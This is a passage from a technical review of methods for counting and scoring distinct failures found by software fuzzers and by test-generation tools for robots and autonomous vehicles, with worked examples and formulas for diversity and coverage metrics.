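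Stack hashes also merge different bugs. About 16 per cent of the hashes occurred with more than one bug, and the rarest bug had no hash of its own. A tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded the only evidence of that bug, even though the same rule counted common bugs hundreds of times.

The counting rule also affected the comparison between fuzzers. AFLFast found far more unique crashes than AFL, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two fuzzers were equally good.) AFLFast found only slightly more bugs per run, with a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. More trials might confirm this small lead, but nearly all of AFLFast's apparent advantage consisted of extra crashes from bugs that AFL also found. Every run found the same three bugs, so the fuzzers could differ only on the other six.

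Even this count depends on judgement. Klees and colleagues would apparently have reported five bugs instead of nine if they had not split the one large change. They acknowledge that another observer might have divided the fixes differently, and that other programs might not show the same pattern. However, no plausible division would bring the count near 595.

### Grouping crashes before anyone has fixed them

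A tester usually has to count bugs before the fixes exist. In *Igor*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) try to infer the causes from the crashes themselves. A crashing input also makes the program do many things unrelated to the crash, which makes crashes with the same cause look different. Their tool therefore searches for variants of each input that run less of the program but still crash it at the same place. It then builds a graph of the code that still runs for each input and clusters the graphs by similarity, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters.

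A robot tester could do something similar by removing parked cars, rain or obstacles from a failing scenario as long as the robot still fails in the same way. The reduced scenario is a better basis for comparison than the full list of parameters, because most of the irrelevant ones are gone. Reduction takes longer for a robot, though. Jiang and colleagues recommend 15 minutes of reduction per crash, which is enough to run a small program many times but may allow only a few rollouts of a robot.

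Igor was tested on 254,000 crashing inputs from ten programs with 39 known bugs. It produced 48 groups from a sample of these inputs, while the usual rules gave counts at least ten times too high. Some of Igor's errors partly cancel out in the total of 48. It merged three bugs into two groups for a program that converts PDF files to images, and split eight bugs into 14 groups for one that checks XML files.

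When the data contained only three crashes from one bug, Igor put them in another bug's group. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the tool generate variants of rare crashes until it had at least 50, and Igor then gave the bug its own group. A robot tester could also run extra scenarios around an isolated failure before clustering, as long as the extra failures don't count toward any search method's score.

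To check Igor's groups, Jiang and colleagues spent about 30 working days labelling the crashes, mostly by applying developers' patches and seeing which crashes stopped. Some of the developers' own labels were wrong. One entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, covered two different bugs. The developer of an audio program confirmed that two other entries, both for that program, described a single bug.

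Bugs in a font program were harder to count because six similar functions had the same faulty length check. The developers repaired five in one patch and the forgotten sixth ten days later, and another patch corrected something the first had missed. Counting by fix gives three bugs, but Jiang and colleagues argue that there was only one mistake. Merging these three bugs into one, along with one similar merger, reduced the program's total from eight bugs to five. They noticed the mistake because Igor had grouped the three sets of crashes, so the tool's output influenced the labels used to grade it. Their argument is still reasonable, since a programmer who understood the mistake the first time could have corrected all six functions at once.

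### Why retraining is a poor test of cause

Much of a robot's software can be patched like any other program. If a planner ignores the size of the car, an engineer can correct the code and rerun the old failures to see which ones disappear. One rerun is often too few, because the outcome may vary between runs. Without any repair, a robot that fails a scenario half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing one rerun, but only about a 3 per cent chance of passing five in a row.

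A learned controller's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts together, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers instead retrain it on new examples, which is far from a minimal fix because it can change the controller's response to many scenes at once.

Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) tested retraining as the fix in *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators*. In their simulations, a robot arm moves three boxes from a conveyor belt to a pallet. A neural network locates the boxes in a camera image, and a conventional controller moves the arm. One version of the arm has a suction gripper and the other has two parallel fingers. Across random and genetic searches, the suction arm failed 1,326 tests and the fingered arm failed 61.

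They then retrained the networks on images from the failures and near misses, and repeated the tests. Only four failures remained across the two arms. If retraining counts as one fix, more than 99 per cent of the failures have one cause, an inaccurate network. This may be true, but an engineer cannot learn from it how many different mistakes the network was making. The networks had also just trained on these same scenes, so passing them is little evidence of how the networks would perform on similar ones.

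The result also conflicts with the researchers' earlier labels. They called a failure "soft" if the network had misjudged a box, and "hard" if the network's estimate was acceptable but the arm still failed. The controller or the gripper would therefore seem to cause the hard failures, yet retraining the network reduced their number from 74 to at most four.

They explain that a more precise estimate can make up for flaws in how the robot moves. For example, a gripper that barely fits between two boxes might succeed if the estimated position is almost perfect, or if an engineer makes its fingers thinner. Either change would prevent the failure, so it is misleading to blame only the estimate or only the gripper.

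Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues examined the remaining failures by hand and found two causes. Both arms sometimes shook before releasing a box, and the fingered gripper couldn't reach between boxes that were too close together. For the second problem, engineers at the company involved suggested spreading the boxes out with a faster conveyor, pushing a box aside before picking it up, or using suction instead. A tester grouping failures by fix has to decide which of these changes are allowed.

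The study also sorted failures into five modes. Two were errors by the network, which misjudged a box's centre by more than 1 centimetre or its angle by more than 5 degrees. In the other three, the robot missed the target location, put a box down at the wrong angle, or got stuck. One test can show several modes. A wrong angle in the network's estimate can lead directly to a wrong angle on the pallet, so the study sometimes counts a cause and its effect as two modes.

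Genetic search found 49 per cent more failures than random search with the suction arm and 26 per cent more with the fingered arm. Its variety scores, based on how many different combinations of modes each search found, were 7.8 against 7.6 with the suction arm and 2.8 against 2.4 with the fingered arm. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each method had only five runs per arm, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in variety, but there is no good evidence here that the extra failures included new kinds.

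### Changing one thing and running the test again

Without a minimal fix, a tester can still ask whether the robot would have failed if one thing had been different. In simulation, the tester can answer this counterfactual question by changing that thing and rerunning the scenario. The change can be one that nobody would make in a finished robot, such as giving it the exact position of every object.

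The robot arm can slip, hit the shelf or fail to detect the cup, depending on where the cup starts. Suppose a tester reruns four of its failures with each of four changes and gets these results.

| Cup's starting position | Firmer grip | Higher path | Second camera | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | Cured | Fails | Fails | Cured |
| 20.4 cm | Cured | Fails | Fails | Cured |
| 60 cm | Fails | Cured | Fails | Cured |
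| 90 cm | Fails | Fails | Cured | Fails |

The tester can group failures whose rows match exactly. This gives three groups, one for each cause. The failures at 12 and 20.4 centimetres are in the same group even though they are 8.4 centimetres apart.

However, the count depends on which changes the tester tries. With only the second camera and half speed, the slips and the shelf collision have identical rows, and the count falls to two. Half speed, like retraining, is a broad change that helps with several problems at once. Adding more specific changes can split groups but never merge them. The tester should therefore choose the list before comparing search methods and use the same list for all of them.

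Most industrial driving programs have separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, so a tester can change what one module passes to the next. For example, the tester can replace the perception module's output with the true positions of all vehicles from the simulator. If the crash no longer happens, perception contributed to it. Otherwise, the tester can do the same with the predicted paths of other vehicles.

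Replaying one module on its own, with the messages it received during the original failure, takes less computation than a full rerun. The replay shows whether a corrected module would have made a different decision, but not whether that decision would have prevented the crash. If the car brakes earlier, its sensor readings change and other drivers react to it, so the recorded messages no longer apply and the tester needs a full rerun to see what happens next. A single network that turns camera images directly into arm movements has no modules to exchange, so the tester is mostly limited to changing the scene or the instruction.

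In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) use reruns to sort the failures of a planner, the module that determines how a car should move. Their simulated car drives straight through a junction, and the planner controls only its speed. Two of the planner's three adjustable settings determine how wide an area it monitors ahead of the car.

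After each collision, they rewind the simulation by two seconds, roughly a human driver's reaction time, and try up to 100 combinations of settings. If any combination prevents the collision, the failure counts as avoidable by this planner. If none does, they give control to a separate driving policy trained to avoid collisions. If that policy also crashes, they call the failure unavoidable. The other cars keep reacting during each rerun instead of repeating their recorded movements.

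Nishiyama and colleagues compared two sets of learned drivers that controlled the other cars, one with similar driving styles and one with varied styles. They ran 15,000 simulations with each set in each of two junction scenes.

| Scene | Other drivers | All collisions | Cured by new settings | Cured only by the other policy | Not cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns right | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
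| Oncoming car turns right | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Leaving out the uncured collisions increases the advantage of varied drivers. In the right-turn scene, varied drivers caused 1.5 times as many collisions as similar drivers, but 1.9 times as many avoidable ones. In the crossing scene, the ratio rises from about 10 to about 13. Varied drivers therefore did not lead merely because they put the car in more situations where it could not avoid a collision.

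The two labels are not equally reliable. A successful rerun proves that the collision was avoidable, because this simulator always gives the same result for the same inputs, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it was unavoidable. Some of the 80 uncured collisions in the last row might have been avoidable with a three-second rewind or a better substitute driver. In others, a car left its route and drove straight at the tested car. An engineer could reasonably set these aside, as ConfVE does with collisions that the tested car didn't cause.

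This sorting doesn't show how many distinct causes there are. The 102 collisions in the last row that new settings prevented could come from one weakness or from dozens, because the search could choose different settings for each collision. In one failure that Nishiyama and colleagues describe, the car ahead stops in a bend. The tested car brakes, then speeds up again and hits it, because the planner checks too narrow an area. A wider area should have prevented the crash, though it might make the car drive worse elsewhere. A tester could find out how many collisions have this cause by applying the same wider setting to all 102 and counting those that no longer happen.

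### Planting faults with known causes

A tester can avoid having to discover the causes of failures by inserting known bugs. Klees and colleagues describe collections of test programs in which each inserted bug produces a distinctive sign, such as an error message, just before the crash. The tester can then tell immediately which bug an input has triggered and discard repeats.

The tester might plant a fault in the robot, such as weakening the gripper by a fifth, delaying the brakes by 0.3 seconds or making the camera ignore dark objects. The tester then needs to rerun each failing scenario with the fault switched off, because the robot might have failed anyway. If the failure disappears, the planted fault contributed to it. If the robot has several planted faults, the tester can switch them off one at a time.

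Planted faults give a comparison a known number of causes to find, which it almost never has otherwise. But they may not resemble the faults that real robots have. A planted brake delay, for example, affects every drive, so most search methods would find it quickly, while a natural weakness may appear only with a particular combination of light, object and angle. A ranking based on planted faults is good evidence about real ones only if some of the planted faults are rare and depend on several conditions.

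### Classification by people

For most robot failures, someone watches the recording and decides what went wrong. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, labelled failures of the driving program Apollo this way. Their search tool, also called BehAVExplor, favours scenarios that bring the car closer to a violation or make it behave in a new way. They compared it with random testing and two other search tools, AVFuzzer and SAMOTA, on four driving tasks. They ran each method on each task five times, for 12 hours each time.

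Cheng and colleagues sorted the violations into 16 classes by what the car did and why it went wrong. Eight classes are kinds of collision, four are ways of crossing a forbidden line and four are ways of failing to reach the destination. In one class, Apollo treats a slow vehicle as if it were parked and doesn't predict its movement. In another, two vehicles block each other and neither moves. BehAVExplor found all 16 classes, AVFuzzer 12, random testing 10 and SAMOTA 8.

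The most informative comparison is with a version of BehAVExplor that had no reward for new behaviour. The table gives the average number of violations per run, followed by the average number of classes.

| Task | Random testing | Without behaviour reward | Full BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight at a junction | 37.8 / 6.2 | 68.8 / 6.0 | 63.6 / 9.4 |
| Turning left at a junction | 34.4 / 4.8 | 87.8 / 4.6 | 78.0 / 8.0 |
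| Following a lane | 15.6 / 4.4 | 58.8 / 4.0 | 50.2 / 5.6 |
| Changing lanes | 38.6 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 3.4 | 61.6 / 5.6 |

(The 61.6 in the last row is the printed total, but its parts add up to 51.6.)

Without the behaviour reward, the tool found more violations on every task but fewer classes of failure. It found slightly fewer classes than random testing, despite producing 1.7 to 3.8 times as many violations. A team that judged by raw count would have removed the behaviour reward, even though it helped the tool find new kinds of failure.

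The classes are open to question. Some name a fault in Apollo, such as a wrong prediction of another vehicle's route, while others name an event, such as a rear-end collision during a lane change. An engineer might merge "no overtaking" with "late lane changing", since in both the car stays behind a slow vehicle for too long. The classes also depend partly on the car's behaviour, so counting them may favour the full tool, which was rewarded for finding new behaviour.

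All three researchers helped classify the failures, but they do not report how often they agreed. They were also judging their own tool. If they knew which method had produced each recording, they could have been readier to see something new in BehAVExplor's failures, even without meaning to. The gap of 16 to 12 is small enough for a few such decisions to matter. The comparison with the version that had no behaviour reward is more convincing, because the difference is in the same direction on all four tasks.

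### Causes inferred from recorded data

Software can look for causes in the recordings instead. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present Causal-Fuzzer, a search tool that builds a causal graph (a set of arrows from causes to effects) for each run. They argue that neither the car's action nor the type of collision is enough to distinguish failures. For example, changing lanes is dangerous only when the next lane is occupied, and a car that accelerates into a collision has a different problem from one that was already braking.

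At each moment of a run, Causal-Fuzzer records which areas around the car contain another vehicle. It also records whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or continuing as before, and whether a collision has happened and who caused it. One of the paper's illustrations divides the area around the car into 32 parts, which gives 39 yes-or-no values in total. A statistical method then estimates which values influence which others. The tool counts a violation as new if its pattern of influences differs enough from every pattern already stored.

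On Apollo, Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 distinct violations by this measure, compared with 42.4 for the best of the other methods. Each is a causal pattern, a combination of circumstances and actions, so one defect can produce several. For example, if Apollo brakes too late for any vehicle that cuts in, there can be one pattern for vehicles from the left and another for vehicles from the right. Cheng and colleagues found 16 classes by hand in the same driving program. The two studies used different tests, but the gap suggests that the causal patterns are much finer than the classes found by hand.

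The arrows are also weaker evidence of cause than a rerun, because the tool infers them from what happened without changing anything. The statistical method assumes linear, additive effects and continuous random influences, but the recorded values are all yes or no. A collision lasts only a moment, so the arrows pointing to it may depend on very few data points. The rule for deciding whether a violation is new still applies a threshold to a distance, although the distance is now between causal graphs. Tang and colleagues checked that their graphs captured what happened in the scenarios. A stronger test would be to remove the vehicle at the start of an arrow and see whether the collision still occurs.

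Vision-language models can also automate this labelling. A tester can give the model the video of a failure, the robot's log and a list of possible causes, and ask it to choose one. Without the list, descriptions such as "the gripper slipped" and "the cup fell from the hand" would count as two causes. The tester should also have the model label the same recordings several times, since inconsistent answers will create false groups.

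The bigger limit is what the recording contains. The two Autoware crashes from *DriveFuzz* looked alike, although one came from a bad setting and the other from the simulator. No person or model could reliably tell them apart from video alone. A model's fluent explanation also doesn't prove that it understands the failure. When Cao and colleagues asked six language models to vary failing runs while keeping what had gone wrong, only 65 of the 180 variants clearly kept it. Choosing a label from a list is easier, but the result is still a reason to test a model on planted faults, whose causes are known, before relying on its labels.

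### Are cause labels too subjective?

Labelling failures by cause is slow. The four methods in the main comparison by Cheng and colleagues produced about 3,100 violations in total, and at two minutes each, one person would need more than 100 hours to watch them. The count also depends on the judgement of whoever does the labelling. The font program's bugs, for example, can be counted as eight or five.

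The usual defence of labelling by cause is that automatic rules involve the same judgement, hidden in the choice of threshold, and the evidence mostly supports this. AutoFuzz's count fell from 169 to 35 when the share of parameters that had to differ rose from a tenth to a fifth, and nothing about the car determines which share is right. In the fuzzing experiment, the disputed decision changed the number of bugs by less than a factor of two, while the automatic rules were wrong by factors of 66 and 6,339. Someone labelling by cause also has to explain why one fix counts as five, and a reader can disagree with that explanation much more easily than with a distance of 0.4.

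But the two kinds of judgement are not equal. A threshold chosen before the tests applies to every search method in the same way, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A person who labels failures one by one can become tired, change standards halfway through or favour a method. Hiding the method's name and shuffling the recordings remove some of these risks. A team can also label only a random sample by cause and use it to choose the threshold for the rest, which takes less work than labelling every failure and lets others see the judgement involved.

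Agreement between two people who label the same failures independently is the usual evidence that the labels don't depend on one person. The plain percentage of matching labels can mislead, because if nearly every failure is a slip, two people will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of failures on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

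Even a high kappa doesn't guarantee a stable count. In the cup example, methods A and B found 15 failures between them: 12 slips, two shelf collisions and one unseen cup. Suppose a second labeller agrees on 14 of them but calls the unseen cup a shelf collision. Then pₒ is 0.93, pₑ is 0.67 and κ is 0.80, which most researchers would consider good. Yet because the unseen cup was the only failure of its kind, A's count drops from three causes to two, and A now ties with B instead of leading.

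To count distinct failures, labellers therefore need to agree on the rare ones, and agreement averaged over all failures barely measures that. A team can check this by counting each method's distinct failures separately with each labeller's labels. If the ranking of the methods changes, the labels are not reliable enough to support it, whatever the kappa. Two labellers can also agree and both be wrong, so the failures that decide the ranking are worth rerunning with the supposed cause removed. In the cup example, this means one more rollout with the cup at 90 centimetres and a second camera.

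## Turning groups of failures into a score

Once a tester has grouped the failures, they need to turn the number of failures in each group into a score for each search method. In the cup example, sorted by cause, method A found eight slips, one shelf collision and one unseen cup, while method B found four slips and one shelf collision on the same budget. A ranks higher on most scores, but B ranks higher on some.

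### Counting groups and measuring how evenly they fill

The simplest score is the number of groups in which a method found at least one failure, which is 3 for A and 2 for B. Further failures in the same group don't change the score.

Coverage divides that number by k, the number of groups that all the compared methods reached between them:

coverage = (groups the method reached) / k.

A's coverage is 3/3, or 100 per cent, and B's is 2/3, or 67 per cent. A method with 100 per cent coverage may still have found only a small part of the robot's weaknesses, because k excludes any group that no method found.

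A percentage also may not show how few groups there are. In Biagiola and Tonella's Parking test, one of the methods they compared with their own averaged exactly 50 per cent coverage when they grouped failures by scene, and all its failures fell into one group in every run. So k must have been 2, because one group out of three would give 33 per cent. A single run could therefore score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and covering one more group raised the score by 50 percentage points.

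Entropy measures how evenly a method's failures are spread over the groups. If pᵢ is the share of the method's failures in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when all the failures are in one group and log₂ k when every group has the same number, so dividing by log₂ k gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. (Biagiola and Tonella's printed formula omits the minus sign, which would make every score zero or negative. Their reported scores are not negative, so this appears to be a misprint.)

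A's shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.92 and a normalised entropy of 0.58. B's shares are 0.8 and 0.2, which give 0.72 and 0.46. The tester has to use the same k for both methods. If the tester divided B's entropy by log₂ 2 because B reached only two groups, B's normalised entropy would be 0.72. B would then score higher than A because it missed a cause.

Entropy, H, is easier to read as an effective number of groups, 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally full groups that would have the same entropy. (With natural logarithms, the tester uses e instead of 2 and gets the same result.) A has about 1.9 effective causes and B about 1.65.

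Entropy can fall when a method finds more failures. Suppose A's first three failures each had a different cause, which gives 3 effective causes. Seven more slips reduce this to 1.9, and another five reduce it to 1.62, below B's score. But A has still found the shelf collision and the unseen cup, and an engineer can ignore the extra slips.

Entropy is therefore a poor main score for a falsifier. It is more useful when someone will use the failures in the proportions the falsifier found them, for example as retraining data, where extra slips reduce the share of other failures.

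A low entropy can also mean that a method found very few failures. A single failure always scores 0, and with 20 groups, five failures can't score above 0.54. In the Humanoid test, every version of Bartlett and colleagues' tool with published results had a median of one or two failures per run and a median entropy of 0 when grouped by trajectory, largely because there were too few failures to spread across groups. In the Parking test, the original Indago also had a median entropy of 0 when grouped by scene, but it found a median of 14.5 failures, so it kept returning to one group. Readers can tell these cases apart only if they see the number of failures next to the entropy.

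### Scores based on distances between failures

Some scores use the distances between a method's failures instead of groups. The average pairwise distance is the sum of the distances between all pairs of failures, divided by the number of pairs. It is 20.3 centimetres for A and 22.4 for B, so B scores higher even though it found fewer causes.

This score favours failures at the extremes. If many failures are spread evenly along a 100-centimetre table, the average distance between two of them is about 33 centimetres. If half are at one end and half at the other, the average is about 50 centimetres, even though the search found failures in only two places.

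Sparseness, as tests of lane-keeping software use the term, takes the distance from each failure to the one farthest from it and averages these distances:

sparseness = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ d(i, j),

where n is the number of failures and d(i, j) is the distance between failures i and j. The table gives the scores for A and B. The last column shows what A would score if it also found ten more copies of each of its eight slips.

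| Score | A | B | A with 80 more slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Coverage | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Effective number of causes | 1.9 | 1.65 | 1.1 |
| Average pairwise distance | 20.3 cm | 22.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Sparseness | 66.4 cm | 42.8 cm | 69.0 cm |

Copies of the slip raise A's sparseness slightly, because each copy is almost 70 centimetres from the unseen cup at 90. Without the unseen-cup failure, A's sparseness would be 39.4 centimetres, below B's. A method could therefore get a high sparseness from two failures that are far apart and any number of copies.

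### A comparison in which some tools had no sparseness

Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, used sparseness to compare nine tools that generate roads for a simulated car with a lane-keeping system. Five had taken part in a 2021 competition, and four were new versions of the researchers' own tool, Deeper. The car failed when more than a set share of it left the lane. For each failure, the researchers took the stretch of road from 30 metres before the departure to 30 metres after it, and compared these stretches using a weighted edit distance.

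They followed the competition's two setups. In the first, each tool had five hours and the car had no speed limit, and they ran each tool five times. In the second, each tool had two hours and the car was limited to 70 kilometres per hour, and they ran each tool ten times.

Sparseness can be calculated only when a run finds at least two failures, and some tools often found one or none. Moghadam and colleagues left a tool out of the statistical tests if it had no sparseness value in more than 20 per cent of its runs. This excluded GABExplore and an older version of Deeper from both the five-hour and two-hour comparisons, and Swat from the two-hour comparison only. GABExplore and Swat found fewer than two failures in around 70 per cent of their two-hour runs.

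Leaving these tools out is reasonable, since there was little to test, but the test also excluded the worst runs of the tools that stayed in. GABExploit found more than 100 failures in some five-hour runs and none in others, and only the runs with a sparseness value entered the test. Its result therefore describes how varied its failures are when it finds enough of them, which is more flattering than a description of its average run. A tester could give the missing runs a score of 0. The formula gives 0 for a run with one failure, because that failure's only distance is to itself, but using 0 for a run with no failures is a convention.

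In the five-hour setup, one new version of Deeper found more failures in each of its runs than any other tool found in any run. Yet its highest sparseness score was below the lowest score for Frenetic, another competition tool. It was also below the lowest score for Swat, which had a score in four runs and found far fewer failures. Copies barely lower sparseness, so repetition alone doesn't explain Deeper's low scores. Its failing roads were probably all fairly alike.

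### Scores based on similarity

Some scores work like an effective number of groups but need no hard boundaries. The ecologists' version, which Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed in 2012, starts from a similarity between every two failures, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. For each failure i, the tester calculates tᵢ, its average similarity to all n failures including itself. The score is

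diversity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln tᵢ).

Failures that resemble many others have a high t and add little to the score. If two failures have a similarity of 1 when they share a cause and 0 otherwise, the score equals the effective number of causes, which is 1.9 for A and 1.65 for B.

Without cause labels, the tester has to choose a similarity function. One option is exp(−d/s), where d is the distance between two cups and s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With s at 0.1 centimetres, A scores 8.3 and B 5.0. With s at 5 centimetres, A scores 2.1 and B 3.5. The choice of s can therefore reverse the ranking, just as the choice of a clustering threshold can. But the score changes only slightly when s does, whereas a slight change in a threshold can merge two groups at once.

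The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced for machine learning, uses the same kind of similarities. The tester puts them in a square table with one row and one column per failure, divides every entry by n, and computes the table's eigenvalues. These numbers describe how the table divides into independent patterns, and here they add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. If similarities are 1 within a cause and 0 between causes, the nonzero eigenvalues are each cause's share of the failures, so the Vendi score is again 1.9 for A and 1.65 for B.

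Between those extremes, the two scores differ. Two failures with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 under Leinster and Cobbold's formula and as 1.75 under the Vendi score, so readers can't compare values across the two scores. The Vendi score also requires a similarity matrix without negative eigenvalues. The function exp(−d/s) guarantees this for positions along a table, but a similarity built from time-warping distances may not. Like entropy, both scores can fall when a method finds more copies of the same failure.

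### Distance from a map of the failing regions

The scores so far use only failures that the methods found. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, first map where a system fails. They run evenly spaced scenarios over the whole allowed range and keep those that fail as a reference set. Their score, the Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), is the average distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure that the search method found:

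CID = (1/|Z|) Σ d(z, nearest found failure),

where the sum runs over the reference failures z, and |Z| is how many there are. Lower is better. A copy of a known failure doesn't change the CID, and a new failure can only lower it or leave it the same.

In the cup example, testing every 2 centimetres gives 19 reference failures: 12 slips, four shelf collisions and three unseen cups. A's CID is 4.0 centimetres and B's is 5.7. B found a failure within 2 centimetres of every reference slip, but the unseen cups are 26 to 30 centimetres from the nearest failure it found. Those three distances make up 84 of the 108 centimetres in B's total.

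The penalty for missing a weakness depends on where that weakness is. If the camera problem were between 68 and 72 centimetres instead, B's CID would be 2.5 and B would beat A, even though B would still have missed the problem.

An earlier score, which Sorokin and colleagues attribute to Nabhan and colleagues (2019), is the share of reference failures that lie within a fixed distance of a failure the method found. With a distance of 2 centimetres, A covers 9 of the 19 and B covers 15, so B leads by 79 to 47 per cent. Most of the reference failures are slips because the grip problem is the widest, so slips count most in this score, which suits mapping. For repair, the tester can calculate the share for each cause and average the three, which puts A ahead by 67 to 58 per cent.

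Sorokin and colleagues used CID to study Pareto optimisation, a kind of search that pursues several goals at once. For a self-parking car, the goals were to bring it close to a pedestrian and to have it moving fast at that moment. The search looks for the best trade-offs, which are scenarios where getting closer to one goal means moving away from another. With two goals, these scenarios form a line, while the failures fill an area, so a search that ends on the line leaves most of the area uncovered. The search may still find failures elsewhere on its way to the line, so an experiment is needed to show how much of the area it covers.

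They tested the parking system, which has three varying parameters, and a program that reads handwritten digits, each with three definitions of failure. NSGA-II, a widely used Pareto method, covered the failing regions less well than random sampling in four of the six cases and equally well in the other two. Rewarding new scenarios and adding fresh ones narrowed the gap by 52.1 per cent on average, but the improved version still did not beat random sampling.

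The result is a fair reason for caution about Pareto methods, but CID particularly favors random sampling. Its reference set is evenly spaced, so it gives better scores to methods that spread their scenarios over the whole range, as random sampling does. A team that wants one example of each weakness, or whose robot rarely fails, might rank the methods differently.

Building a reference set also takes many rollouts. Three parameters with 20 values each require 8,000, and Parking's 24 parameters would require almost 17 million even with two values each. For this reason, Sorokin and colleagues do not recommend CID as a general measure. A coarse grid takes fewer rollouts but can miss whole weaknesses. Testing the cup at 5, 15, 25 centimetres and so on would find slips but no shelf collisions or unseen cups.

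### When methods find different numbers of failures

A found ten failures and B five, so A had more chances to include a rare cause. Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large catch and a small one. Their usual correction, rarefaction, calculates how many groups a random selection of m failures would contain on average:

E(m) = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m)].

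Here n is the method's total number of failures, nᵢ is the number in group i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is 0 if b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that the selection contains no failures from group i.

The tester draws 5 of A's 10 failures to match B. The selection always includes a slip, because A has only two other failures. The probability of missing the shelf collision is C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 126/252, or one half, and the same is true of the unseen cup. The expected number of causes is therefore 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, equal to B's. All five failures are slips in 22 per cent of selections, and all three causes appear in another 22 per cent.

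On this evidence, A's failures are no more varied than B's in samples of equal size. The methods are still not equally good, because A found its ten failures with the same budget as B and deserves credit for that. Rarefaction discards half of those failures, but the engineer who receives A's results has three problems to repair instead of two. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, defines a fuzzer's efficiency as the number of distinct discoveries per test, so a method gets full credit for finding more within its budget.

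Equalising the number of failures makes sense when the difference has nothing to do with the methods, for instance because a team labelled 50 failures from one method and only 20 from another. It also makes sense when someone will use only a fixed number of failures. For example, an engineer with time to watch five recordings would see about two causes with either method.

If the methods had different budgets, it is better to compare them at the same number of rollouts. For random sampling, any random subset of rollouts works. An adaptive search chooses later rollouts based on earlier ones, so the tester should cut off its log at the smaller budget and count what it had found by then. For example, five random failures from A contain two causes on average, but its first five could all have been slips.

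A tester who samples at random and knows how likely each group is can calculate the expected score without running any tests. emptysqua.re's *How Long Must I Test* gives the expected number of groups found in n random tests as Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ], where pᵢ is now the chance that a single test lands in group i. With the cup placed at random, the chances are 22 per cent for a slip, 6 per cent for a shelf collision and 4 per cent for an unseen cup. On average, twenty rollouts reveal 2.3 of the three causes, and fifty still reveal only 2.8.

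### Estimating the groups that no method found

The chances pᵢ are usually unknown, but the failures already found contain some information about what is missing. If many groups have only one failure, there are probably others that the search has not reached yet. If every group has turned up many times, there are probably few. The Chao1 estimate, which takes its name from the statistician Anne Chao, turns this idea into a number. In the version that still works when no group has exactly two failures, the estimated total is

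s + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)),

where s is the number of groups found, f₁ the number with exactly one failure and f₂ the number with exactly two. A has f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0, so its estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 causes. B has f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, so its estimate is 2, with none missing. The true number is 3. Errors of this size are to be expected with five or ten failures.

As Shape of Code points out, predicting the total number of distinct faults requires a record of every time each fault appeared. Every other step tries to remove near-duplicates, but a team that deletes them from its log can no longer make this prediction.

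A related formula, the Good-Turing estimate, puts the chance that the next test will reveal something new at f₁ divided by the number of tests. If A and B each used 100 rollouts, the chance that the next rollout reveals a new cause would be about 2 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented the estimate while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

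Böhme applied these methods to software testing by treating each test input as an animal that an ecologist has caught, and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The formulas assume that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. Random sampling meets this assumption, but most falsifiers violate it because they choose new scenarios near earlier failures or deliberately away from them.

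Suppose A's search now tries positions close to its two rare failures and finds another shelf collision at 60.2 centimetres and another unseen cup at 90.2. Every group now has at least two failures, so the Chao1 estimate drops from 4 causes to 3, which suggests that the search has found every cause. Yet these two rollouts provided no information about the rest of the table. A search that avoids repeats makes the estimate too high instead. If it finds ten failures in ten groups, the estimate is 55 groups, mainly because the search was designed not to visit any group twice.

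Böhme checked how much this matters for AFL, a fuzzer that Klees and colleagues also tested. AFL favours inputs similar to those that produced new behaviour. He ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates became more accurate as it generated more inputs, despite the biased sampling. This is encouraging, but he calls the study preliminary, and a fuzzer can run far more tests than a robot simulator. A robot campaign with a few dozen failures may end long before the estimation errors become small.

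Even for fuzzers, the evidence is limited. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have lacked reliable test cases with known answers for checking such estimates. Planted faults could provide these test cases for robots.

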